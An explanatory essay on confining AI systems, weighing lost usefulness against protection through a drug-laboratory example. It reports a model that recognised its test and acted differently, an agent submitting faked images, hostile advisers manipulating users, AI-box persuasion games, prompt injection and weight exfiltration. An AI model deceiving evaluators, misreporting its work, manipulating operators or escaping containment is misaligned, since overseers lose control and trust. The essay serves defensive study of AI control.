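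The laboratory could supply the published papers on a disk and its own results in a file without connecting the AI to anything. Current information goes out of date, so someone has to keep supplying it. Experiments require communication in both directions, because someone has to carry out the AI's instructions and report the results.

### Learning a lot from a little

If a very intelligent system could work out nearly everything from a few observations, withholding information would barely reduce its usefulness, but it would also give little protection. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that intelligence can get much more out of scarce data than people assume. In its story, humans have an average IQ of 140, and their astronomers see stars flicker at a rate of one a second. Each star becomes either brighter or dimmer by a factor of 256, so each flicker carries 1 bit. The flickering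 stops after a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits, then starts again ten years later.

The astronomers work out that each batch is a picture of another universe. By the third batch, physicists have a good though incomplete theory of that universe's laws, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The senders turn out to be rather slow beings running our universe as a simulation, and the humans eventually get out of it.

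Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He claims only that the theory would be among the hypotheses under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's. The third frame matters because two positions give only a speed, while three can show that the speed is changing. At 30 frames a second, an apple starting from rest falls about 0.5 cm between the first two frames and 1.6 cm between the next two. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for that fall differ by roughly one part in a billion, which over 2 cm is less than the width of an atom, so no webcam could tell them apart.

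He also sets out two theoretical limits. The first is that a single bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. This limit is generous, since 20 well-chosen bits could pick out one explanation from a million equally likely ones. The second, which matters more for a box, is that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The laws of physics are short and apply everywhere, so almost any observation is evidence about them. But a video of an apple contains no evidence about which patients stopped taking their pills last spring, or which mutation a local strain of tuberculosis carries.

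A drug laboratory works mostly with particular facts of this kind. Even where the laws would settle a question in principle, someone still has to calculate the answer. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine an ideal reasoner with infinite computing power that weighs every hypothesis a computer could express. A real machine that knew all of physics would still struggle to calculate what a new compound does to a liver.

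The same distinction limits what a confined AI could work out about its keepers. Many kinds of mind are compatible with the same physics, so the AI can't work out from physics alone how to persuade a particular chemist. The humans in the story are very good at using information, but they still need a supply of it. They learn about the senders by watching them for millennia and then talking to them. After that they get internet access, read the senders' physics papers and send orders to the senders' laboratories.

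Nobody has settled how large that supply has to be. Babcock and colleagues contrasted Yudkowsky's view with that of Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, who argued that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation. Babcock's group thought the existing theory couldn't answer practical questions about what a system could learn from a given body of text.

### Results that take time

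The technology writer Kevin Kelly gave the opposing view in The Technium's *Thinkism*, titled after his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was arguing against the forecast that progress will leap suddenly once AI passes human ability, but his argument applies to any system that can only think. Kelly says that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the existing literature, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary data. He also says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He concludes that a system that can't experiment can have "thoughts but not results".

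Kelly anticipated the reply that a fast computer could simulate the experiments. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but people have to test the simulation against real cells, which grow at their own pace.

Kelly quotes a prediction that a superhuman AI would solve protein folding in a few hours and then order custom proteins by email. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape. It did no experiments, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. Kelly was right that the knowledge had to come from experiments, but he seems to have underestimated how much could still be learned from existing ones, which was Yudkowsky's point.

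His argument is weakest in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory, as the results of 2026 confirmed. Theoretical physics is similar. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers used the models to solve two open problems in black hole physics. The models also designed three working electronic devices, but someone had to build the devices to confirm that they worked.

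An AI may help the tuberculosis laboratory most by choosing better experiments. Suppose the search for a drug takes ten rounds of experiments, each with two months of planning and six months in the laboratory.

| What the AI contributes | Rounds | Months per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 8 | 80 months |
| Instant planning | 10 | 6 | 60 months |
| Instant planning and better choices, so that half the rounds are enough | 5 | 6 | 30 months |

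To choose experiments well, the AI has to see the result of one round before it plans the next. A sealed machine that had to plan every round in advance would lose much of this benefit. But the channel for results can be very slow if the experiments are slow too. If each round takes six months, a chemist can type in the outcome twice a year, and the AI will do almost as well as one with a direct connection to the instruments.

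The loss is far greater when conditions change quickly. An AI steering a robot arm needs to know within a fraction of a second whether a bottle it is holding has slipped. Anthropic writes, in a passage quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that many of AI's potential benefits, such as faster laboratory research, depend on its acting in the physical world. An AI limited to typed reports could still plan an experiment, but chemists would have to do all the physical work.

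### What an AI needs to know about people

Yudkowsky and Kelly disagree about how much an AI can learn from the information it is given. Babcock and colleagues hoped to develop value learning inside the box. This requires information about people's preferences, both stated and shown in their behaviour, but they noticed that the same information would help an AI manipulate people.

The tuberculosis laboratory would face this conflict too. Treatment takes months, and a drug does little good if patients stop taking it. To design a treatment that people will finish, the AI needs to know whether they give up because of nausea, the journey to the clinic, or shame. With that information, it would also understand something about how to get people to do things.

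Babcock and colleagues hoped that some subset of the data would be enough for an AI to learn values but too little for it to manipulate people, though they expected value learning to weaken any protection that relied on hiding information. The laboratory could at least give the AI anonymous statistics about the thousands of patients it serves and nothing about the four chemists who read its answers. This would stop the AI from tailoring an argument to one chemist's divorce or debts, but not from using arguments that work on nearly everybody.

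Babcock and colleagues also proposed several ways of hiding information. Developers could leave out sensitive material and use a filter to catch any that slipped into a larger dataset. They could let the AI interact only with a virtual world containing few clues about the real one. The strictest version would put all the AI's computations inside the virtual world and require a proof that a full description of that world reveals nothing important about what lies outside. The researchers doubted that anyone could produce such a proof.

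All of this assumes an advantage they thought the developers had, which is that researchers control everything a confined AI learns from. That assumption was reasonable in 2017, but it doesn't fit today's language models well, because they learn from much of what people have written, including papers about how to test AI.

The company Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, a test in which a model manages a simulated business for a year. According to thezvi, Andon Labs found in a recent case that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test. The model had read the paper about it and knew that the company publishes reports of misbehaviour. It suspected that suppliers' failures were tests and that some other traders were fake. It placed small orders without bulk discounts and paid 40% more for its goods, and its results were disappointing. Andon Labs attributes part of this to the model's caution about financial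 risk, and also mentions trouble with memory.

A simulated world can be a poor substitute for the real one, because a model that recognizes the simulation may behave differently in it. To withhold the knowledge that makes this recognition possible, developers would have to train a new model without it. Cutting off an existing model's internet connection doesn't remove what it has already learned.

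### Scores with and without tools

Testing a model with and without tools gives an estimate of how much knowledge it already contains. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page about Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 56.8% correctly by reasoning alone and 64.7% with tools. *System Card*, a forum page on Anthropic's June models, reports 59.0% and 64.5% for the later Claude Mythos 5.

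The tools for Mythos Preview were web search, web page fetching and code execution, including code that could call the other tools. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. Another model then read every transcript, and any answer that had come from such a site counted as wrong. Mythos Preview could also work through up to 3 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, by condensing its notes every 50,000. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects code execution and a longer working period as well as access to the web.

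Without any of this, Mythos Preview scored 7.9 points lower, or about 198 questions, and Mythos 5 scored 5.5 points lower, or about 138. Both models kept around nine tenths of their score. Each score has a sampling error of about 1 point, so Mythos 5's smaller drop may be due to chance rather than a sign that models are coming to need their tools less.

Two other tests, Chartography (charts) and BenchCAD (computer-aided design), suggest a different pattern. In the scores thezvi lists, the gain from tools also shrinks from an older model to a newer one. But a better model makes fewer errors, so the tools have fewer to correct. The last column of the table therefore divides the points gained with tools by the points the model was missing without them.

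| Test and model | Without tools | With tools | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 13% |
| Chartography, Opus 5.5 | 64% | 89% | 69% |
| Chartography, Fable 5.2 | 73% | 92% | 70% |
| BenchCAD, best earlier Claude model | 49% | 65% | 31% |
| BenchCAD, Fable 5.2 | 75% | 83% | 32% |

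By this measure, tools helped the newer model as much as the older one on charts and design. Such tools can run inside a box. In an earlier post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi says that Python tools helped every model on BenchCAD, and Python can run on a sealed computer. A developer who forbids all tools because some reach the internet gives up a lot of usefulness for no extra isolation.

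Confinement threatens only the web tools. On this exam, even those could probably work from stored copies, because the questions have settled answers that don't depend on recent news. For the same reason, an exam of this kind can't measure what an AI loses by lacking fresh information, such as a trial's failure last week.

The loss is also modest compared with the pace of progress. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November, 9.7 points above Mythos 5 in June. If the score without tools rose by a similar amount, Fable 5.2 without tools would beat Mythos 5 with all of them. This is more reassuring for a laboratory that wants a good answer than for a company whose competitor has the same model with a connection.

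### Letting data in without letting it give orders

A box can admit information but restrict what that information may affect, rather than exclude it. This matters for agents that read email and web pages, where an outsider can plant instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A web page might contain a hidden instruction to forward the files of the agent's owner.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that deals with this by dividing the work. Suppose a chemist asks an agent to send the latest trial summary to Anna.

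1. One model reads the chemist's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program: find the summary, look up Anna's address, send the one to the other.
2. A second model reads untrusted text when the program needs something from it, such as an address buried in an old email. It has no access to tools, so it can't send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and blocks any step that would send it somewhere the rules forbid.

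If the summary contains a planted order to send it to a rival firm, the order reaches only the model that can't carry it out, not the one that wrote the plan.

Debenedetti and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel. An agent using the CaMeL defence completed 77% of the tasks with a security guarantee, and an agent without it completed 84%. The restricted agent therefore completed about seven fewer tasks, a loss of about one in twelve of those the unrestricted agent could do.

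The amount of usefulness lost can vary widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. CaMeL loses very little when the request itself determines the steps. But if the chemist writes "do everything on the list Anna sent this morning", the steps are in the email, which the planning model isn't allowed to read. Letting the email set the plan would reintroduce the vulnerability that CaMeL was designed to remove.

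CaMeL also protects a trusted model from hostile text, which is the reverse of protecting people from a hostile model. A malicious planner could write a harmful program, and only the rules on data would restrict it. The experiment is still relevant to boxes because it shows that an agent under tight controls can work with private and fresh data and remain nearly as useful on most tasks.

Developers can also train models to ignore planted instructions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test run by the security company Gray Swan. Such training doesn't rule out any type of task, but while it makes attacks succeed less often, it doesn't guarantee that the next one will fail.

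Isolating an AI sometimes lets its users give it more information. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet. The model could read the agencies' files but could not learn from them or from the open web. In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory put an OpenAI reasoning model on its Venado supercomputer and moved the machine to a classified network for scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories.

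An intelligence analyst can paste a secret report into a chatbot on the isolated network, but not into an ordinary one. Giving up the outside connection lets these users work with private data, but they lose fresh information, which has to come in by whatever route the agency permits. The tuberculosis laboratory might make the same exchange, since its patients would have more reason to let an AI read their records if it couldn't send them anywhere.

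### A brief in and a file out

Test scores and secret networks don't show how much ordinary paid work an AI could do from inside a box. The best evidence comes from *Remote Labor Index* (2025), for which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and game development. Each project has a written brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The professionals took 11.5 hours on the typical project and 28.9 hours on average, and together the projects cost about $144,000.

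An agent receives the brief and the files and is instructed not to ask questions. It returns its own version of the work. People compare this version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects if the count covers all 240. The projects are close to the kind of work a boxed AI could do, because the client hands over everything at the start, nobody talks to the AI while it works, and it delivers once.

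However, the agents were not in a box. Mazeika and colleagues gave some of them outside services for generating images, speech and video, and told them to install whatever software those tools required. Others had a remote computer with a mouse, a keyboard and a command line. The researchers also kept a list of blocked web domains in case an agent found a professional's finished work online, so at least some agents must have been able to reach the web. The agents did well at retrieving data and collecting information from websites, among other tasks.

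By mid-2026 the agents had even more resources. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, says each had 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and tools for operating a computer. The budget was $150 a project for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for other models, while the average attempt in 2025 had cost $2.34. So better models don't explain all of the rise from 2.5%.

The reasons for failure in 2025 partly indicate how much of the 41.3% would remain if the agents were confined. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing or malformed parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and others drew a house whose appearance changed between views. The professionals who supplied the briefs and files had done the same jobs from them, so the agents had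 enough information, and browsing would not have fixed these faults.

More access didn't always help. GPT-5 passed 1.7% of projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it could also operate a screen and mouse. The difference is only about four projects against two, so it proves little, but it gives little reason to think that these agents were limited by too few ways to use the computer.

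One improvement from 2026 needs no outside contact. 新智元 describes a second agent that acts as a demanding client. It opens the files, takes screenshots, checks them against the brief and sends the work back until the work passes or the money runs out. With this arrangement, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% on the index. The Center for AI Safety, which helped to create the index, credits the second agent with turning larger budgets into better work. This is a form of experiment, since the first agent tries something and learns whether it works. Both agents could run on the same sealed computer.

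A box for this kind of work would therefore need a wide range of software, copies of reference material and its own image, speech and video generators. Most of the successful projects could then probably go ahead, except those that collect data from live websites. A direct test, giving the same agent the same projects with and without a connection, would be well worth running.

The finished work is a wide channel, though. A 10-megabyte file holds 80 million bits, and some of the projects are games and web pages, which the client will run as programs. Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a piece of work, partly because the faults were obvious in 2025. They also had the professional's version for comparison, which a real client wouldn't. 新智元 reports that GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and that evaluators could detect this only by opening the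 model itself.

### How much work has this form

An automation rate of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues chose projects that fit the form. They started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork and found 43 suitable. Some of the other 21 failed because they depend on contact with the world:

- Tutoring needs a conversation with the client.
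- Project management needs a team.
- Testing a client's website means using a live service.
- Local photography takes somebody with a camera.
- Improving a site's rank in search engines can be judged only after a wait.

The researchers excluded other categories for reasons unrelated to confinement. They left out desktop software because evaluators couldn't view it in a browser, most legal work because it involved personal information, and most content writing because AI could already do so much of it. A boxed AI could attempt all three. I roughly estimate that at least two thirds of Upwork's categories contain work that starts with a brief and ends with a file, though this is a share of categories, not of money. The final set covers only 23 categories, and Upwork itself doesn't include jobs such as bus driving or nursing.

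The share of projects an AI completes can differ from the share of pay it earns. Manus passed 2.5% of projects in 2025 but earned $1,720 of the $143,991 available, or 1.2%, because it succeeded mostly at lower-paying jobs. The share of pay that Claude Fable 5.2 could earn may likewise differ from 41.3%.

### Where stored copies are enough

A confined AI that works from stored copies of information loses the least usefulness when the facts it needs don't change. A mathematician's definitions, a programming language's manual and a client's floor plan will be the same next month. The AI can therefore prove theorems, write software to a specification, edit video and draw plans inside a box, as long as its keepers supply the material it needs and let it run programs there.

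When work depends on changing facts, the loss of usefulness depends on how quickly those facts change compared with how often the keepers deliver new ones. Suppose they bring a fresh copy every 30 days, so it is 15 days old on average. If one relevant fact in 10,000 changes each day, about 0.15% of the copy will be wrong at a typical time, and few users would notice. Medical literature is probably closer to this than to the market for flights, where a month-old price is useless. Keepers can deliver more often, but each delivery is another chance for something to get in that shouldn't.

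Some other jobs, such as booking flights and answering a shop's customers, require live contact. Offline training could make an agent better at both, as OpenAI intends with its offline world, but however capable the agent becomes, it can't do either job for a customer until somebody connects it.

A confined AI could help with most of a tuberculosis laboratory's work. The chemists could give it the published literature, their own results and the outcome of each round of experiments. They would lose some time carrying information in and would have to do the laboratory work themselves. But an AI that reminded patients to take their pills and answered their questions at night would need a connection to every patient.

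## How much harm a narrow channel can carry

An AI with a connection to every patient could also mislead thousands of people. Whether narrowing the connection could prevent harm depends on the kind of harm. The AI might talk an operator into opening the box, it might give an answer that does damage when somebody acts on it, or data might leak out, such as patients' records or a copy of the AI itself. A harmful answer may take only one bit, while an argument takes thousands and a copy of the AI takes trillions.

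### The AI-box experiment

The best-known evidence about persuasion is a game from 2002, meant for people who say they would simply refuse to release a boxed AI. One player acts as the AI and the other as its gatekeeper, and they talk in a private text chat. Yudkowsky, who devised it, set these rules among others:

- The gatekeeper must keep talking for at least two hours, but may resist in any way, even by dropping out of character.
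- The AI player may not offer money or make threats outside the game. Inside it, the AI player decides how tests turn out, so a gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer gets one.
- The gatekeeper alone decides on release and may not consult anyone.
- Only a deliberate release counts. The AI player doesn't win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a dangerous blueprint.
- Afterwards the players reveal only the outcome, unless both agree to say more.

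Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games. He promised to pay Nathan Russell $10 and David McFadzean $20 if they kept him in, and both let him out. By his later account, he then played three games for larger sums, winning one and losing two. Others have repeated the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, another player describes giving in.

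Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Because the players keep the conversations secret, nobody else can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument that a real AI could use. A gatekeeper might, for example, have given in because a surprising result would make people take the danger more seriously, which would be no reason to release a real AI.

The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to accept only opponents who favoured boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Such opponents would be a fairly demanding test of his claim, but he later said that those in the three games for larger sums did not seem sincerely convinced that they couldn't be persuaded. The first two opponents had only $10 or $20 at stake, and none of the games involved a dangerous machine. Later players volunteered, and nobody keeps a register of games,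 so those in which nothing happened may have gone unreported. A commenter in *The hardcore AI box experiment* thought the game was trivially easy for any gatekeeper who really wanted to win.

The games are still good evidence against the claim that no text could change a determined person's mind, since an ordinary human did it. They are weak evidence about narrow channels, because the rules require a wide one. At 40 words a minute, a player can type 4,800 words in two hours, or about 230,000 bits, and can answer every objection as it comes up.

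### Longer messages and more claims

Researchers have since used large samples and published methods to measure how well language models persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

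Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. So a short message that allowed no reply still had about two thirds of the conversation's effect.

A later study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers. These models sent 294 words a message, almost at once. When they were held to roughly the debaters' pace, with about 55 words a message and a 92-second wait, they did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that had beaten them.

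| Restriction | Compared with | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One 200-word message from GPT-4o | A conversation with GPT-4o | 71% |
| One 200-word message from GPT-4.5 | A conversation with GPT-4.5 | 66% |
| Messages of about 55 words at human speed | Messages of about 294 words, almost at once | About 70% |

In the last row, the restricted models sent less than a fifth as many words but lost only about 30% of their effect. Their checkable claims fell from about 37 a conversation to 12. Across the study, persuasion was more closely associated with the number of claims than with the number of words, so length seems to matter mainly because longer messages have room for more claims. In a smaller experiment, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), the models' typical first replies ranged from 87 to 191 words. The number of words people received did not predict how far their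 values shifted, although the study could have missed a small effect.

None of these experiments tested messages shorter than a short paragraph. They show that a note keeps most of the persuasive force of a conversation, but not how much an item from a list would keep.

### From opinions to operators

Participants in these studies were paid to chat, were not told to resist, and lost nothing by changing a rating. An operator guarding an AI would know it might be hostile and have a standing order not to release it. Moving someone from 40 to 54 on a scale of agreement with a housing policy is much easier than getting that person to break such an order.

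*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an operator's position. The study covered four practical decisions, including how much of a computer to open to a coding agent, and gave each of 120 people two helpful AI advisers and two with a hidden goal. In the computer case, the hostile adviser's goal was to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory. Across the four decisions, hostile advisers succeeded 65.4% of the time. Some participants might have made the same choices anyway, nobody had warned them about this particular adviser, and the files were not real. An operator should do much better, but the result is a bad sign for any box whose users think of the AI as a colleague.

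Training probably helps people resist persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some participants first did a role-playing exercise about how language models learn. Across three scenarios combined, including a request for a donation, they were less likely to be persuaded, though not immune.

Other differences make the operator's position worse. The conversations in the 2026 debating study lasted 14 minutes on average, while an operator might talk to the same AI for years. If each conversation had a one in a thousand chance of success, the AI would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand conversations. A future AI may also be far more persuasive than the models in these studies. The models that escaped in 2026 used technical means, so their escapes are of little help in estimating how often a trained operator would give in, and nobody can yet give a trustworthy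 figure.

### Answers that do damage

Even an operator who would never let the AI out of the box will act on its answers, because getting answers is the reason for having it. *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. It was more persuasive than humans with a financial incentive, both when truthful and when deceptive, and its persuasion affected how much the quiz takers earned.

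People became less compliant over repeated interactions once the AI's unreliability was exposed. This protects them from an AI that is often wrong, but not from one that gives a hundred correct answers and then a wrong one about an important drug. If a laboratory learns only ten years later that the drug damages the liver, the warning comes too late. People also cannot rely on their sense of when something is false. In the 2026 debating study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had made things up.

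An AI can do harm with very little bandwidth. Twenty bits are enough to identify one compound out of a million, whether it is a cure or a poison. Removing the poisons from the list helps, but a self-fulfilling forecast can still do damage, and two harmless answers can be dangerous when combined.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to make the AI write drily, with no stories or emotional appeals. The chemists would lose almost nothing, but they would gain little protection. In the 2025 study, models told to use facts were the most persuasive, while models told to appeal to moral values did worse than those with no particular strategy. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not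 reliably predict whether it changed what people believed or did. A filter for manipulative language could therefore leave much of the danger in place. The factual claims that make an answer persuasive also make it useful, so removing them to reduce the harm would make the answer less useful too.

Under a stricter, fixed format, the laboratory could accept only a form with a formula, a predicted strength and a toxicity score. This would prevent the AI from making arguments, but it would also leave the chemists without an explanation that could help them find a mistake.

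Readers might get an explanation from a weaker model that they trust. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had the small model Claude Haiku draft an answer, put ten yes-or-no questions to the stronger Claude Opus, and revise the draft. Haiku writes every word the reader sees, and Opus contributes only ten bits. This arrangement loses most of the stronger model's value. On geometry problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had failed, Haiku got 37.3% right with Opus's help, compared with 28.1% when it answered its own ten questions. On problems from Humanity's Last Exam chosen the same way, the figures were 7.9% and 6.5%. The scores with Opus's help are generous, because Opus could see the correct answers while it replied.

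Taking away the operators' power to release the AI reduces its usefulness much less. Yudkowsky's game gave one gatekeeper sole authority, but a real laboratory can let chemists read the answers and let only a security officer who never reads them release the AI. The AI would then have to persuade a chemist to persuade the officer. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a related rule for employees who want access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval.

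The chemists must also lack the practical means to release the AI. Babcock and colleagues warn that an action that frees an AI, such as plugging something in, can look harmless, especially to non-experts. This rule doesn't protect against a harmful molecule, because chemists need the authority to make molecules.

A month's wait before any release, with no contact with the AI in the meantime, would add some protection by giving the AI's influence on an operator time to weaken. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and in the 2026 study about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The wait would not disrupt ordinary use, since the laboratory would still receive its answers every day.

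Resetting the AI between questions discards its work to keep it from learning about its operators, but keeping it ignorant may help less than people expect. Information about the listener added only about 0.4 points in the 2025 study, and a personality profile gave the hostile advisers in *LLM Wardens* no significant advantage. But those profiles were short, and an AI without resets could study an operator for months. A reset also doesn't erase the operator's memory, so doubts the AI plants in one session can grow in the next. Rotating the operators would prevent that, but new operators wouldn't know which of the AI's earlier answers had turned out to be wrong.

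Wachowiak and colleagues tested another defence, a second AI that reads the conversation and privately warns the user about manipulation. It cut the hostile advisers' success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, though it was a weaker model than the advisers. It also lowered the helpful advisers' success rate by 8.6 percentage points, partly by mistaking ordinary discussion for manipulation. If one conversation in a hundred were hostile, the warnings would prevent 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones in every 10,000 conversations. The warnings would be worth having only if a manipulated decision did at least 24 times as much damage as a spoiled one.

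### Guarding the weights

A bandwidth limit works very well against the theft of a large model. An attacker who stole a model's weights could run it elsewhere without safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced what it called preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its models' weights. It expects the limits eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who had broken into much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before somebody noticed.

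The defence depends on the weights being large. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte (a trillion bytes), as much as 333 million pages of text. If the keepers let out one gigabyte a day, copying out all the weights would take about 1,000 days.

| What leaves the system | Approximate size | Time needed at 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| A 200-word persuasive message | 1,200 bytes | 0.1 seconds |
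| A page of text | 3,000 bytes | 0.3 seconds |
| The AI's side of a conversation in the 2026 debating study | 11,000 bytes | 1 second |
| Records of 10,000 patients, at ten pages each | 300 megabytes | 7 hours |
| The weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 1,000 days |

At this output limit, stealing the model's weights would take almost three years, but the limit still allows about 87,000 persuasive conversations every day. Lowering it enough to block a persuasive page would also block a useful one, because the two are the same size. Small secrets get through as well, since a password takes only about a hundred bits.

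The margin is narrower for the weights of a busy commercial model. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for everyone on Earth. If the text could be compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up about a tenth as much space as the weights. A small experiment for the post achieved slightly less than one bit per token, and at one bit the books would be about as large as the weights. Greenblatt put the chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network at about 25%, and the chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence at about 60%. He later became less optimistic because developers were building smaller models.

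*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of security rules, calls for hardware that enforces the limit even if nobody detects the theft. It sets the same condition: the model must be much larger than the outputs people need from it. When it isn't, the standard requires other protections. The tuberculosis laboratory would easily meet the condition. If it limited output to the 100 pages a day it needed, copying a terabyte would take about 9,000 years.

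A data limit applies only to the connection being measured. Covert channels can carry additional data, and one that is far too slow to transmit a model's weights may still be fast enough for a short message.

### As the channel narrows

The three harms respond very differently as the laboratory tightens its box.

| Most the AI may send | Time to copy a terabyte of weights | Persuading the reader | Worst answer |
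|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | No real obstacle | Anything |
| One page a day | About 900,000 years | Probably most of the effect of a conversation | Anything that fits on a page |
| One compound a day from a list of a million | About a billion years | No room for a written argument | The worst compound on the list |

The risk of the weights leaking falls in direct proportion to the channel's bandwidth, and becomes negligible well before the chemists lose anything they need. As the channel narrows, the AI's ability to persuade falls slowly at first. It must drop steeply somewhere between replies of a paragraph and replies that only pick an option, but no experiment has found where. The damage from a bad answer depends on which answers the chemists allow and what they do with them. If they ask whether a drug is ready for patients and will act on the reply, a single wrong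 bit can cause serious harm.
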